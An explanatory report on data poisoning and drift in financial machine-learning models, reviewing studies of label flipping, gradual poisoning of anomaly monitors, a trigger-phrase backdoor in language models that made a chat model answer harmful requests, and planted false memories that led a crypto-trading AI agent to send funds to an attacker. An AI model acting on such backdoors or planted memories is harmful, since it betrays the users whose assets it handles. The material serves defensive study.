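In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues trained a small neural network on daily prices of Google shares from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on prices up to 2018. The network takes 30 days of price changes and gives a "buy" or "sell" signal with a 14-day horizon. For the attack, they trained a clean model, used a trading simulation to calculate the profit on each 30-day window of training data, and swapped the labels of the least profitable 10%. They then trained a new model on the altered data.

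The clean model made a simulated profit of $2,748, and the poisoned one lost $915. That is a 133% fall in profit, which is probably the source of the survey's claim that the attack increased losses by more than 130%, although the clean model had no losses to increase. Accuracy fell only slightly, because the attack targeted the trades with the most money at stake. A firm that monitored only the share of correct forecasts could easily have missed the attack.

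The experiment compares one clean model with one poisoned model on one company's shares, so chance may account for part of the difference. The poisoned model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 5.8 on the test data, compared with 2.65 for the clean model. But another clean model in the same paper had a loss of 4.95, and Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference between the two clean models to retraining from random starting values. They did not test a model with a random 10% of its labels flipped, so the result does not show how much the targeting contributed. The attacker needs access to the firm's training data and model, so the paper points to malicious employees and network breaches.

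Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, used a dataset of one million insurance claims and a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They flipped 5% of the labels at random and reported that recall, the share of fraudulent claims the model caught, fell from 88% to 47%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, fell from 79% to 38%.

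These figures do not fit with the others in the paper. Kure and colleagues report that the poisoned model wrongly flagged only 2.8% of honest claims and had an overall accuracy of 74.5%. With 47% recall, accuracy would be that low only if about 45% of all claims were fraudulent. Precision would then be about 93%, not the reported 38%. Calculating accuracy from the recall, precision and false alarm rate instead gives about 95%. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, and the paper cites no source for the claims data that others could use to check them.

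The paper also describes the attack in two ways, as flipping 5% of fraud labels and as flipping 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels. The difference is large when fraud is rare. If 30,000 of the million claims are fraudulent, flipping 5% of the fraud labels hides 1,500 frauds and leaves 28,500 correctly labelled, so it is hard to see why recall would fall by almost half. Flipping 5% of the honest claims as well adds 48,500 false "fraud" labels, more than the number of true ones. This could do serious harm, but it would also raise the recorded fraud rate from 3% to 7.7%, which an insurer should notice.

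Random label flipping does not always damage a random forest as badly as Kure and colleagues report. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 20% of the training labels at random, their random forests lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, their images fell into ten classes of equal size, so false labels could not outnumber the correct ones in a rare class, as they can in fraud data.

The older loan experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is more careful. They used data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict a loan's interest rate from details of the loan and the borrower, and reported averages over five runs. They used 1,400 of the dataset's 887,383 loans and rescaled the interest rates so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

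When poisoned records made up 20% of the training data, the paper's strongest search-based attack on one type of linear model produced a mean squared error of 0.0376, compared with 0.027 for an earlier attack. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 19% and 16% of the range of interest rates. In this case, a cruder attack that needed little knowledge of the training process did 11% more damage than the search-based one.

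The paper reports a maximum 155.7-fold increase in error across its models and datasets, which cover medicine doses and house prices as well as loans, but it does not attribute that figure to loans. The loan model made large errors even before poisoning, and the attacks did less damage to it than to models of data that fitted a straight-line relationship well. Many financial models also predict noisy outcomes, so broad sabotage may do less relative damage to them too.

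### Why 250 documents were enough

In these experiments, the attacker controlled 5–20% of the training data or labels. For a bank with 90 million records, 5% is 4.5 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoor in a language model can need far less poisoned data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

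The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, three times in each configuration and 72 models in all. The larger models were trained on far more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

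The likely reason, as the card-fraud example suggests, is that the trigger almost never appeared in clean text, so extra clean text did not counteract what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to a thief. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor in an existing chat model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The model answered harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them otherwise. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The researchers also planted a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

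None of these models approved loans, scored payments or traded shares. A financial firm that fine-tunes a language model on customers' emails has some reason to worry, since outsiders write the emails. But the result does not mean that 250 false records can corrupt a credit or fraud model. Such a model uses a limited set of inputs that appear throughout its data, so clean records often contradict a planted pattern. Its labels also usually come from the firm or other customers, whereas the attacker in these experiments wrote both the trigger and the response.

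### Changing a relationship but not the totals

Some banks use generative models to produce artificial customer records, which they can share or use for testing with less risk to privacy. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together in such a model's output, but not how often each one occurs overall.

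Suppose a lender has 10,000 loan records. Half of the borrowers applied by phone and half by computer, and 4% of each group defaulted. An attacker changes "computer" to "phone" in the records of 100 borrowers who defaulted, and "phone" to "computer" in the records of 100 who repaid.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applied by phone, defaulted | 200 | 300 |
| Applied by phone, repaid | 4,800 | 4,700 |
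| Applied by computer, defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| Applied by computer, repaid | 4,800 | 4,900 |

There are still 5,000 phone applicants and 400 defaults, so a check of each column's total would find no difference. But the default rate is now 6% for phone applicants and 2% for the others. A generative model trained on these records would reproduce the link, and so would a credit model trained on the generated data.

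In the general form of the attack, the attacker raises the probability that both features are present by ε, raises the probability that neither is present by ε, and lowers the probability of each case where only one is present by ε. The overall frequency of each feature stays the same. If the features were unrelated before the attack, their correlation becomes ε divided by the square root of u(1 − u)v(1 − v), where u and v are the frequencies of the two features. In the loan example, ε is 0.01 and the correlation is about 0.10.

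Mohus and colleagues proved that the attack changes the association and tested it on two image generators, using photographs of celebrities and food. In these tests, the attack shifted the associations without an obvious loss of image quality. They did not test it on financial records. The attacker must know the dataset and be able to alter part of it, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

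They also argue that checking every pair of features is impractical. This argument is more convincing for images, where an attacker can choose any visible feature, than for a table with named columns. A dataset with 200 columns has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The lender would find it harder to decide which changes are suspicious, since real relationships between features also shift over time.

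### The borrower who times repayments

Suppose a borrower owes $3,000 for most of each month on a credit card with a $5,000 limit. The card company reports the balance to a credit bureau on the 28th. The borrower pays off $2,500 on the 27th and runs the debt up again the following week. The bureau records that the borrower is using 10% of the limit instead of 60%, and their credit score rises.

The recorded balance is accurate, but the borrower has changed what the lender sees without becoming a safer customer. This is gaming rather than poisoning, because the borrower wants a better decision today and doesn't care what the lender's model later learns from the record. Paying on the 27th because it was payday would be ordinary behaviour, but it would leave exactly the same record.

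The record still enters the training data. Suppose 9,000 borrowers really do keep low balances and 2% of them default, while another 1,000 time their repayments so that their recorded balances are low, and 8% of them default. The training data then contains 10,000 borrowers with low recorded balances and 260 defaults, a rate of 2.6%. Learning this higher rate would be correct, because a low recorded balance is now a weaker sign of safety than it used to be. The careful borrowers may have to pay slightly more for credit because others time their repayments.

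The lender cannot observe borrowers' intent, but it does not need to know it to repair the model, because the same records have the same effect whatever the motive. It could use the average balance over the month instead of the balance on one day. But intent affects how much damage a given number of people can do. Borrowers who game their scores change the model by accident, whereas a poisoner solves the two-level problem and picks the records that change it most.

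A group might take out 300 small loans that share an unusual feature and repay them all on time so that the lender's model learns to treat the feature as a sign of low risk. The group then borrows heavily through new accounts with that feature and disappears. This is data poisoning because the group made the early repayments to plant a backdoor in the model, even though they are as genuine as those of the borrower who pays on the 27th.

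### How realistic is the threat?

Poisoning is a serious threat to financial firms only if outsiders can add to or alter the training data, a small amount of poisoned data is enough to corrupt the model, the firm fails to notice, and the attack is profitable.

Outsiders can add to some training data because customers and merchants create many of a firm's records. Jagielski and colleagues argue that regularly updating a model makes poisoning easier, because the firm keeps taking in new records that attackers may have supplied. But a criminal who can add a payment usually can't choose its label or edit old records, and the share-price attack by Gallagher and colleagues required that kind of access. The claim that attackers can tamper with training data is therefore strong for added records but weak for altered ones, unless the attacker is an employee or has broken into the firm's systems.

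How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the goal. In the loan experiment, damaging the whole model took a substantial share of the data, and an outsider would struggle to supply millions of payments. A narrow backdoor can work with a few hundred records if the trigger is rare. But outsiders rarely know which details are both rare and used as inputs by the model, and they can't retrain a bank's model to check.

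Broad damage is also easier to notice. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that label flipping may show up as unusual test errors, though only after the victim has paid for the training. Khan and Abusaqer found that a backdoor barely affects ordinary test results. But finance has a safeguard that image experiments lack, because stolen money eventually leads to a complaint, a default or a trading loss. The firm will therefore probably notice the theft, though it may never learn that someone had trained its model to allow it.

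The weakest claim is that poisoning is profitable, because that assumes the attackers know the trigger will work and when the bank will retrain. If the 250 payments in the backdoor example were for $500 each, the attackers would have to move $125,000. Even if they got back all but a 2% fee, they would spend $2,500 before stealing anything. Forty frauds of $500 would then bring in $20,000. Without knowing the trigger and the schedule, they are gambling, and their payments leave investigators a trail of accounts. A thief with stolen card details can instead try payments that the current model is likely to miss. These objections apply less to saboteurs, who may not need a profit, and to dishonest employees, who may already know the inputs and the schedule.

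The evidence in this section comes from experiments, and none of the studies documents an attack on a model in use at a bank, insurer or trading firm. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025) reports that a director of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, sees model poisoning as a new risk to underwriting, claims and fraud detection. The warning is informed, but it is not evidence that such attacks have happened. A lack of public cases would not show that firms are safe, since they could mistake poisoned labels for clerical errors and have little reason to publicise an attack.

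The most plausible attackers are employees who can change labels and organised groups that already control many accounts. Their most plausible aim is to create a narrow error that they can exploit quickly. An outsider is much less likely to ruin a large bank's entire fraud model with a handful of records. Retraining every night also helps a patient group, which can spread its records over many updates and watch how the model's decisions change.

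## Gradual poisoning of models that keep learning

In gradual poisoning, an attacker spreads poisoned records over many updates, adding so few to each batch that every batch can look normal while the effects add up. If the firm checks new data with a model that also keeps learning, earlier poisoned records will already have shifted the standard that model applies to later ones.

### Moving the centre of normal behaviour

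Suppose a bank monitors the size of a customer's payments, which average $100 with a standard deviation of $20. The monitor keeps a running centre c, which starts at $100, and accepts any payment within a distance r of it. After each accepted payment x, it moves the centre by a fraction η of the gap:

new c = c + η × (x − c)

Rejected payments don't affect the centre. From here on, amounts are in standard deviations from the customer's true average, so $100 is 0 and $160 is 3.

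An attacker who wants larger payments to pass should make each payment as large as the monitor allows, c + r. This raises the centre by ηr. Honest payments average zero, so each one pulls the centre back by ηc on average. If a share ν of the accepted payments comes from the attacker, the average change per payment is

η × [νr − (1 − ν)c]

This is zero when c = νr / (1 − ν), so the centre settles near that point. With r = 3 and ν = 5%, it settles at 0.16, or about $3 above the true average. When η is 0.05, random variation in honest payments moves the centre by about as much, so the bank would struggle to notice the attack, but the attacker would also gain very little.

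If the attacker makes all the payments, nothing pulls the centre back, so it keeps rising. Each payment is within $60 of the centre when the monitor checks it, and raises the centre by ηr, which is 0.15 standard deviations, or $3, when η is 0.05. The centre moves 10 standard deviations, from $100 to $300, in about 67 payments. A $300 payment would pass after only 47, once the centre is above $240.

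The calculation covers one measurement and assumes that the attacker knows c and r, that the customer's habits don't change, and that the monitor accepts every honest payment. The last assumption fails as the centre rises, because the monitor starts to reject the small honest payments that would have pulled the centre back the most. The last column of the table includes the effect of these rejections, assuming that honest payments follow a normal curve.

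| Attacker's share of payments | Settling point if the monitor accepts all honest payments | Settling point if it rejects those out of range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 2.00 | none |
| 100% | none | none |

Once the attacker makes about a third of the payments, the honest ones can no longer hold the centre, and it keeps rising.

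### Why forgetting old data helps the attacker

Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved the ν/(1 − ν) limit in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, for a computer security monitor that looks for attacks in network traffic. They also compared monitors that forget old data with monitors that keep everything.

If a monitor starts with n points and never discards any, each new point has less influence than the one before. After i attack points, the centre has moved at most r × ln(1 + i/n). If the monitor keeps only n points at a time, an attacker who supplies all the new data can move the centre by r × i/n. With a window of 20 points, which corresponds to an η of 0.05, moving the centre 10 standard deviations takes 67 attack points, as before. If the monitor started with 20 points and never discarded any, the attacker would need about 540.

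However, a monitor that keeps all its old data soon barely adapts. After 10,000 payments, each new payment moves it only a ten-thousandth of the way towards the new amount, even if the customer has changed jobs and now spends twice as much. Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for choosing which old point to drop, including the oldest, a random one and the one most similar to the new point, but none stopped the attacker's steady progress.

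They then used real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on web servers, and calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. But the attacks started very close to the accepted range, at most 0.18r outside it. In the payment example, that would be like getting a payment of $171 accepted when the limit is $160. To steal $300 at a time, an attacker would have to move the limit much further.

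Kloft and Laskov also proposed a safeguard based on false alarms. As the centre moves, more honest points fall outside the range and trigger false alarms. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit, the firm restores an earlier version of the monitor and stops updating it. In the payment example, the monitor normally rejects 0.27% of honest payments. This rises to 0.5% when the centre has moved by about 0.4 and to 6.7% when it has moved by 1.5, so a limit of 0.5% would stop the attack early.

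The safeguard needs a lot of legitimate data, because one customer's 50 payments a month are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It is also useless for a dormant account that a criminal has taken over, since there are no legitimate payments to set off false alarms.

### Monitors that also learn the normal spread

Kloft and Laskov kept r fixed, but many monitors also adjust their range to the data. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a network monitor based on principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which data vary. An attacker can add traffic that varies in the same way as a planned attack, so that the monitor treats this variation as normal.

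A simple version of the payment monitor shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the bank resets r to three times the standard deviation of recently accepted payments, and the attacker makes equal numbers of payments at the upper and lower edges. The centre doesn't move, but the standard deviation s settles where

s² = (1 − ν) + 9νs²

With ν at 5%, the accepted range widens from 3 to 3.9. At 10% it reaches 9, and above 11% it grows without limit. An attacker who moves only the centre needs about a third of the payments to cause runaway growth, so learning the spread as well makes this monitor much easier to corrupt.

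Rubinstein and colleagues responded with a method that gives extreme points less influence on the estimated variation. Kloft and Laskov kept the ordinary average but limited the attacker's share of the data and the number of false alarms. Reducing the influence of extreme points has a drawback in finance, because the model also learns less from honest but unusual transactions, such as a customer's first rent payment or car purchase.

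More complex monitors are not necessarily easier to shift with poisoned data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that keep learning while they monitor industrial equipment for attacks, and judged them fairly robust to gradual poisoning. A bank therefore can't use the formulas for a running centre to work out how much poison its neural network could withstand.

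### One customer's profile or everyone's

A profile built from one customer's behaviour is far more exposed to poisoning than one pooled over many customers. A criminal who takes over a dormant account supplies all of its new data. In an active account where the real customer still makes half the payments, the criminal's half is well above the one-third share needed to move the centre indefinitely. If the bank pools 10,000 similar customers and the criminal controls ten of them, the share is 0.1% and the centre moves by only 0.003 standard deviations.

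But customers differ, so a pooled profile has a wider range. Suppose payments across all customers also average $100 but have a standard deviation of $200. With r at three standard deviations, the monitor accepts anything up to $700. The criminal can steal $300 at once without poisoning the profile. A bank can require each payment to pass both the individual and the pooled check, so that the pooled limit still applies after someone has corrupted the individual profile.

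The bank can also slow the attack. An attacker who makes all the payments needs d/(ηr) of them to move the centre by a distance d. Lowering η from 0.05 to 0.01 raises this number from 67 to 333, but the centre then takes more than 70 payments, instead of about 15, to adjust halfway to an honest change in spending. Reducing r from 3 to 2 instead raises the number to 100, but the monitor then rejects 4.6% of honest payments.

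A cap on total movement gives a firmer guarantee. If the centre may move by at most one standard deviation from a value that someone has approved, the monitor never accepts anything more than four standard deviations above that value, a limit of $180 in this example. The guarantee fails if the approved value resets automatically. With monthly resets, an attacker could still move the centre 10 standard deviations in ten months. Someone therefore has to review customers who reach the cap, and many of them will simply have started spending more.

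### Gradual attacks on fraud models

Most financial models have too many parameters for a simple formula to predict where they will settle, so researchers treat the attack as a planning problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attackers who considered the order in which a model receives data did significantly better than those who ignored it. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard produced near-optimal attacks without knowing what data would arrive later in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019).

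*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) shows how an early batch can make a later one more harmful. For a small update, the resulting change in the model's loss on clean data is approximately

change in loss ≈ −β × (gradient on clean data) · (gradient on new batch)

Here β is the size of the update, and each gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that data fastest. If the gradients point the same way, training on the new batch also improves the model on clean data. The attacker wants them to point in opposite directions. Both gradients depend on the current parameters, so the attacker can use earlier batches to move the parameters to values where the final batch does more damage.

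These studies are mostly about learning methods in general. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), researchers had developed most attacks against static systems, although many real applications, including bank fraud detection, process data in a continuous stream.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, came closer to real conditions. They added artificial frauds to two datasets of real bank transactions and retrained several fraud-detection models during the attack. The simulated attacker had taken over customers' accounts and built a substitute for the bank's model to find fraudulent payments that the bank would probably miss. Missed payments entered the training data as legitimate, and as the model changed, the attacker could steal larger amounts.

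When the attacker had full knowledge of the bank's model, they went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 victims. When they had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected 55% to 91% of attacks, but the attacks lasted up to a couple of months, long enough for the attacker to steal €41,995 to €388,342 on average.

This is the strongest evidence here that gradual poisoning could work against a bank. The attacker had no access to the training data or labels, and didn't need unusual-looking records, because each fraud imitated the victim's own payments. But the frauds were artificial. A missed fraud also helps the attacker only while it keeps its "legitimate" label, so victims who check their statements every week would cut the attack short.

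Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank alters some legitimate payments to look like fraud, labels them as fraud and adds the ones its model misses to the training data. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise usually reduced the amount stolen by 32% to 96%. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, which could mean blocked payments for many more honest customers.

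### The jump from 0.73% to 30%

Zeng and colleagues cite a more dramatic result as evidence that slow poisoning could affect credit and fraud models. By their account, the misclassification rate on artificial data was 0% after one round of poisoning, 0.21% after five, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen.

The numbers match those in the original paper by Zhan, Zhang and Zhou (2024), *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*, but that paper labels them differently, as the "attack result", a term it never defines. They can't be the share of test points the model got wrong, because the experiment had only 200 points in total and 0.21% of 200 is less than half a point.

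Zhan and colleagues trained a small neural network on 100 artificial points with two features each, then updated it with five new points per round. The attacker apparently supplied all the new points, as in the payment example with ν at 100%, so the model had received 75 poisoned points after 15 rounds. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, and no bank would train a fraud model on so little data.

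A sudden jump in errors after many rounds with little visible effect is still plausible. In the payment example, the monitor rejects a $300 payment through the first 46 updates and accepts it after the 47th, although the centre moves by the same $3 each time. A firm that watches only the error rate could miss an attack until the model's boundary reaches a group of payments that matters. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether this happens in credit or fraud models, and their figures do not show how many rounds it would take.

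### False memories in agents that handle crypto-assets

Agents that store notes face a similar problem. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can trade crypto-assets and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps one conversation history for all users and apps, and gives the agent parts of it when the agent has to act.

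The researchers sent an agent a message on the chat platform Discord that contained a false record of earlier instructions and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user on the social network X later asked it to transfer some crypto-assets, the agent sent them to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost money.

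Patlan and colleagues then tested agents on more than 150 tasks with over 500 attacks. With the strongest model, false instructions in outside data, such as a web page, almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the agents to distrust suspicious content or ask the user for confirmation protected them much less against false memories than against other attacks.

Further training a smaller model on examples that included false memories worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, but that test covered only simple, single-action tasks. The main benchmark placed false memories directly in the agents' histories, so it measured their effect, not how often an attacker could plant them. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

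A single false note in an agent's memory can do more damage than a single false payment, because the agent may follow the note as if it were an instruction, while the payment moves an average only slightly. Sharing a memory among many users also spreads the poison to all of them, whereas pooling many customers' payments dilutes it.

False memories can accumulate too. ElizaOS stores successful transfers, and a new request looks more normal to the agent if similar ones have gone through before. In one test, where the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer, no defence based on written instructions stopped a malicious request made on X. A successful theft would be stored as another successful transfer.

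### Does retraining remove the poison?

Frequent retraining also brings in clean data, which should dilute the poison and eventually replace it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning, though it lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a topic for future research. Zhan and colleagues mention earlier work on federated learning in which a model could recover significantly if the attacker stopped for several rounds.

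The payment monitor recovers if the attacker stops early. When the centre is one standard deviation too high, about 15 honest payments bring it halfway back. But if the attacker has moved it by 10 standard deviations, the monitor accepts only values between 7 and 13. It rejects practically every honest payment, so the centre never returns. The customer would soon complain, unless the account was dormant.

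If a bank retrains a model from scratch each night on the last 90 days of data, a planted record affects 90 nightly versions and then drops out. Retraining every hour would bring the record into use sooner but wouldn't remove it sooner, because the length of the window determines how long it stays. An attacker who needs 250 records in the data at all times can keep them there by adding about three a day.

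If the bank instead continues training from the previous parameters, the poisoned data can keep affecting the model indefinitely. Under the online-learning rule from the first section, a clean payment without the backdoor's trigger leaves the trigger's parameter unchanged, because the trigger's input is zero. Some training programs shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which would slowly weaken the backdoor. In a neural network, many patterns share the same parameters, so clean data can also weaken a backdoor indirectly, as Souly and colleagues found with one of their backdoors.

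This kind of fading is not reliable, however. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) tested 11 methods for learning a series of tasks. Attackers who didn't know the model's details could damage its performance on earlier or later tasks by poisoning the data at any point in the series.

Retraining can strengthen the poisoning if the model's mistakes become its training labels. In the experiment by Paladini and colleagues, each missed fraud entered the training data as a legitimate payment, so every update helped the attacker until the bank caught the fraud. Updating the model more often helps the bank only if correct labels also arrive quickly.

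Retraining an agent's language model does not remove a false record from the agent's memory. A better-trained model may ignore the record, as in the fine-tuning test, but someone still has to delete it and any later records it influenced, such as one that lists a transfer to the attacker's address as a success.

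## Unexpected data with no attacker behind it

Unexpected data can come from customers changing their habits, a recession, or software that sends numbers in the wrong unit. A training program fits these records just as it fits records planted by an attacker. A model's own decisions can also skew the data it later learns from.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. For a card payment, let x be the inputs and y the outcome, either fraud or legitimate. Each kind of drift needs a different repair.

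Input drift is a change in P(x), how common each kind of payment is, while P(y | x), the probability of fraud for a given kind of payment, stays the same. The card bank's records contain about 110 large payments a day to new merchants abroad, 27% of them fraudulent. If customers start ordering more from foreign websites and this number doubles, 27% is still the right score for each of these payments. But the bank now blocks about 160 honest payments a day instead of 80, and may want to change its threshold. Input drift can also make the model's scores less accurate overall when payments move into combinations of facts that were rare in its data. The card model adds up the effects of its three facts, and if that gives the wrong score for a rare combination, the error has little effect until the combination becomes common.

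In outcome drift, P(y) changes, but frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. Suppose a gang buys a batch of stolen cards and fraud rises from 1,000 to 4,000 payments a day, with the same mix of merchants, countries and amounts. The odds of fraud become four times as high for every payment, so adding ln 4, or about 1.4, to the model's constant of −8 corrects all the scores. The score for a large payment abroad to a familiar merchant rises from 7.6% to about 25%, so the bank should block the payment, but it will let it through until the constant is updated.

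In relation drift, P(y | x) changes by different amounts for different payments, so no single correction works for all of them. Suppose banks add a security check to foreign payments, and criminals switch to domestic ones. The number of frauds stays at 1,000 a day and customers shop as before, but the correct parameter for "abroad" falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A large payment to a new merchant abroad should now score 4.7%, but the model still scores it at 27%, so the bank keeps blocking these payments while domestic frauds go through.

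Statisticians usually call these three covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. A bank can detect input drift the same day from the payments alone, but it has to wait for the labels to detect relation drift. Retraining then takes effect slowly. A month after criminals change their behaviour, two thirds of a 90-day training set still describes the old pattern, so the model fits a mixture of old and new.

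The same event can be a different kind of drift depending on which inputs the firm records. In an earlier example, phone applicants defaulted more often until the lender's own advertising brought in phone applicants with less debt. For a model without data on debt, this changes the relation between phones and default, but for a model that includes debt, there are just fewer heavily indebted applicants and its predictions are still right.

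### When the data are simply wrong

Sometimes the records change even though the activity they describe hasn't. Suppose a payment processor that handles 10% of the bank's payments starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars. A $40 purchase arrives as 4,000, so the model treats almost every payment from that processor as unusually large. Small, legitimate payments to new merchants abroad now score 27%, so the bank immediately starts blocking them.

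The effect on training is slower and in the opposite direction. Suppose the bank normally sees 20,000 large payments a day, 2% of them fraudulent. The fault adds about 98,000 ordinary payments a day to the "large" group, almost all of them honest. After a month, the recorded fraud rate for "large" payments in the 90-day training data falls to about 0.8%, and the parameter for a large amount drops from 3 to roughly 2.1. A genuinely large payment to a new merchant abroad now scores about 13% and goes through. Even if the processor then fixes its software, the faulty records stay in the training data for up to 90 more days unless the bank corrects them.

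Filling a missing field with zero can be worse, because zero usually means something. In the card model, a missing merchant country would become "domestic". In a loan model, a missing income would become no income. Suppose a lender's branches don't record the incomes of long-standing customers. The lender has 950 of these records, with 19 defaults, and 50 records of people who really had no income, with 10 defaults, a rate of 20%. Filling the missing incomes with zero produces 1,000 records with an income of zero and a default rate of 2.9%, so a model trained on them offers the next applicant without an income a loan on good terms.

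A stale feed repeats an old price as if it were current. Suppose a company's shares trade in London and New York, and the New York feed freezes at $100 while the real price in both cities rises to $101. When the feed recovers, the recorded New York price jumps to $101. A model trained on these records learns to buy in New York whenever London is higher. The 1% profit looks safe, but nobody was selling at $100. Cohen and colleagues describe this problem in options data, where old quotes listed as live can make prices look inconsistent. A trading system could learn to exploit the apparent free profit. A frozen price also has no volatility, so a model that takes bigger positions in calm markets would increase its position just when it has no current prices.

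A training program learns from faults in its data as if they were information, because it receives only numbers and labels and picks up any pattern that reduces its loss. Random typing errors mostly make real patterns harder to detect. Software faults are more dangerous because software makes the same mistake every time, and a consistent mistake can predict the outcome in the training data.

Removing implausible values helps less in finance than elsewhere, because a recorded price fall of 30% in one minute could be a data fault or a real crash. Cohen and colleagues note that extreme values are common in financial data, and that standard methods for limiting them can bias a model, especially about extreme events. They also warn about timing. If a record's timestamp is too early, or the firm prepares old data using later information, the model appears to forecast something that was already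 in its data. Misdated news, which the next section covers, can have the same effect.

### Covid-19 and the banks' models

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, reported that around 35% of the banks saw their models perform worse. They thought the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers reduce or pause payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models, so the problem was not limited to machine learning.

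The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports a sample of 17 British and nine foreign banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. The 35% therefore represents nine banks. The banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and the survey did not cover how much money was at stake or whether the models updated themselves.

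The survey also came too early to capture the whole effect. Five months into the pandemic, few loans made under the new conditions could have defaulted, and forbearance, such as payment holidays, was hiding trouble on older ones. Retraining credit models faster on data from this period would have made them underestimate defaults more. Suppose 1,000 borrowers lose their jobs and 200 of them would normally default, but 150 of those 200 agree a payment holiday with the bank, so it records only 50 defaults. A credit model that retrains on these records learns that 5% of people who lose their jobs default, instead of 20%, and keeps using the lower figure after the payment holidays end.

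Half of the banks expected the pandemic to make machine learning more important to them, and none expected it to become less important. The Bank of England concluded that firms should monitor and validate their models more continuously instead of relying on static tests.

### Zillow's two explanations

Zillow, the US property website, began buying homes in 2018. It made owners a cash offer based partly on its pricing models, renovated the homes and resold them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses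 for the fourth quarter, but the actual losses were smaller, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results*.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting first, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". On an earnings call the same day, Zillow (2021) said that it needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead and had aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold. It had made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

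Zillow's forecasts failed to keep up when home price growth accelerated in early 2021. Growth then slowed sharply, although prices didn't fall. Suppose prices are rising by 1.5% a month when the company values a $400,000 home. After six months at that rate, the home would sell for about $437,000, but if growth slowed to 0.5% a month, it would sell for about $412,000. The $25,000 difference is about 6% of the home's value, three times the margin Zillow allowed itself. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said that "COVID broke our models" across the industry.

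The other explanation is that Zillow made a business decision. Barton told analysts on the call that the company could solve its operating problems and, in most markets, its forecasting problem. The obstacle was the capital it would have to risk to become 10 or 20 times larger, the scale at which it thought it could offer competitive prices. Zillow said in a statement, which appears in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that this growth would need too much equity capital and bring a far lower return than it had imagined. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, and renovations had fallen behind. But the two explanations overlap, because less reliable forecasts meant the business needed more capital to survive a bad quarter.

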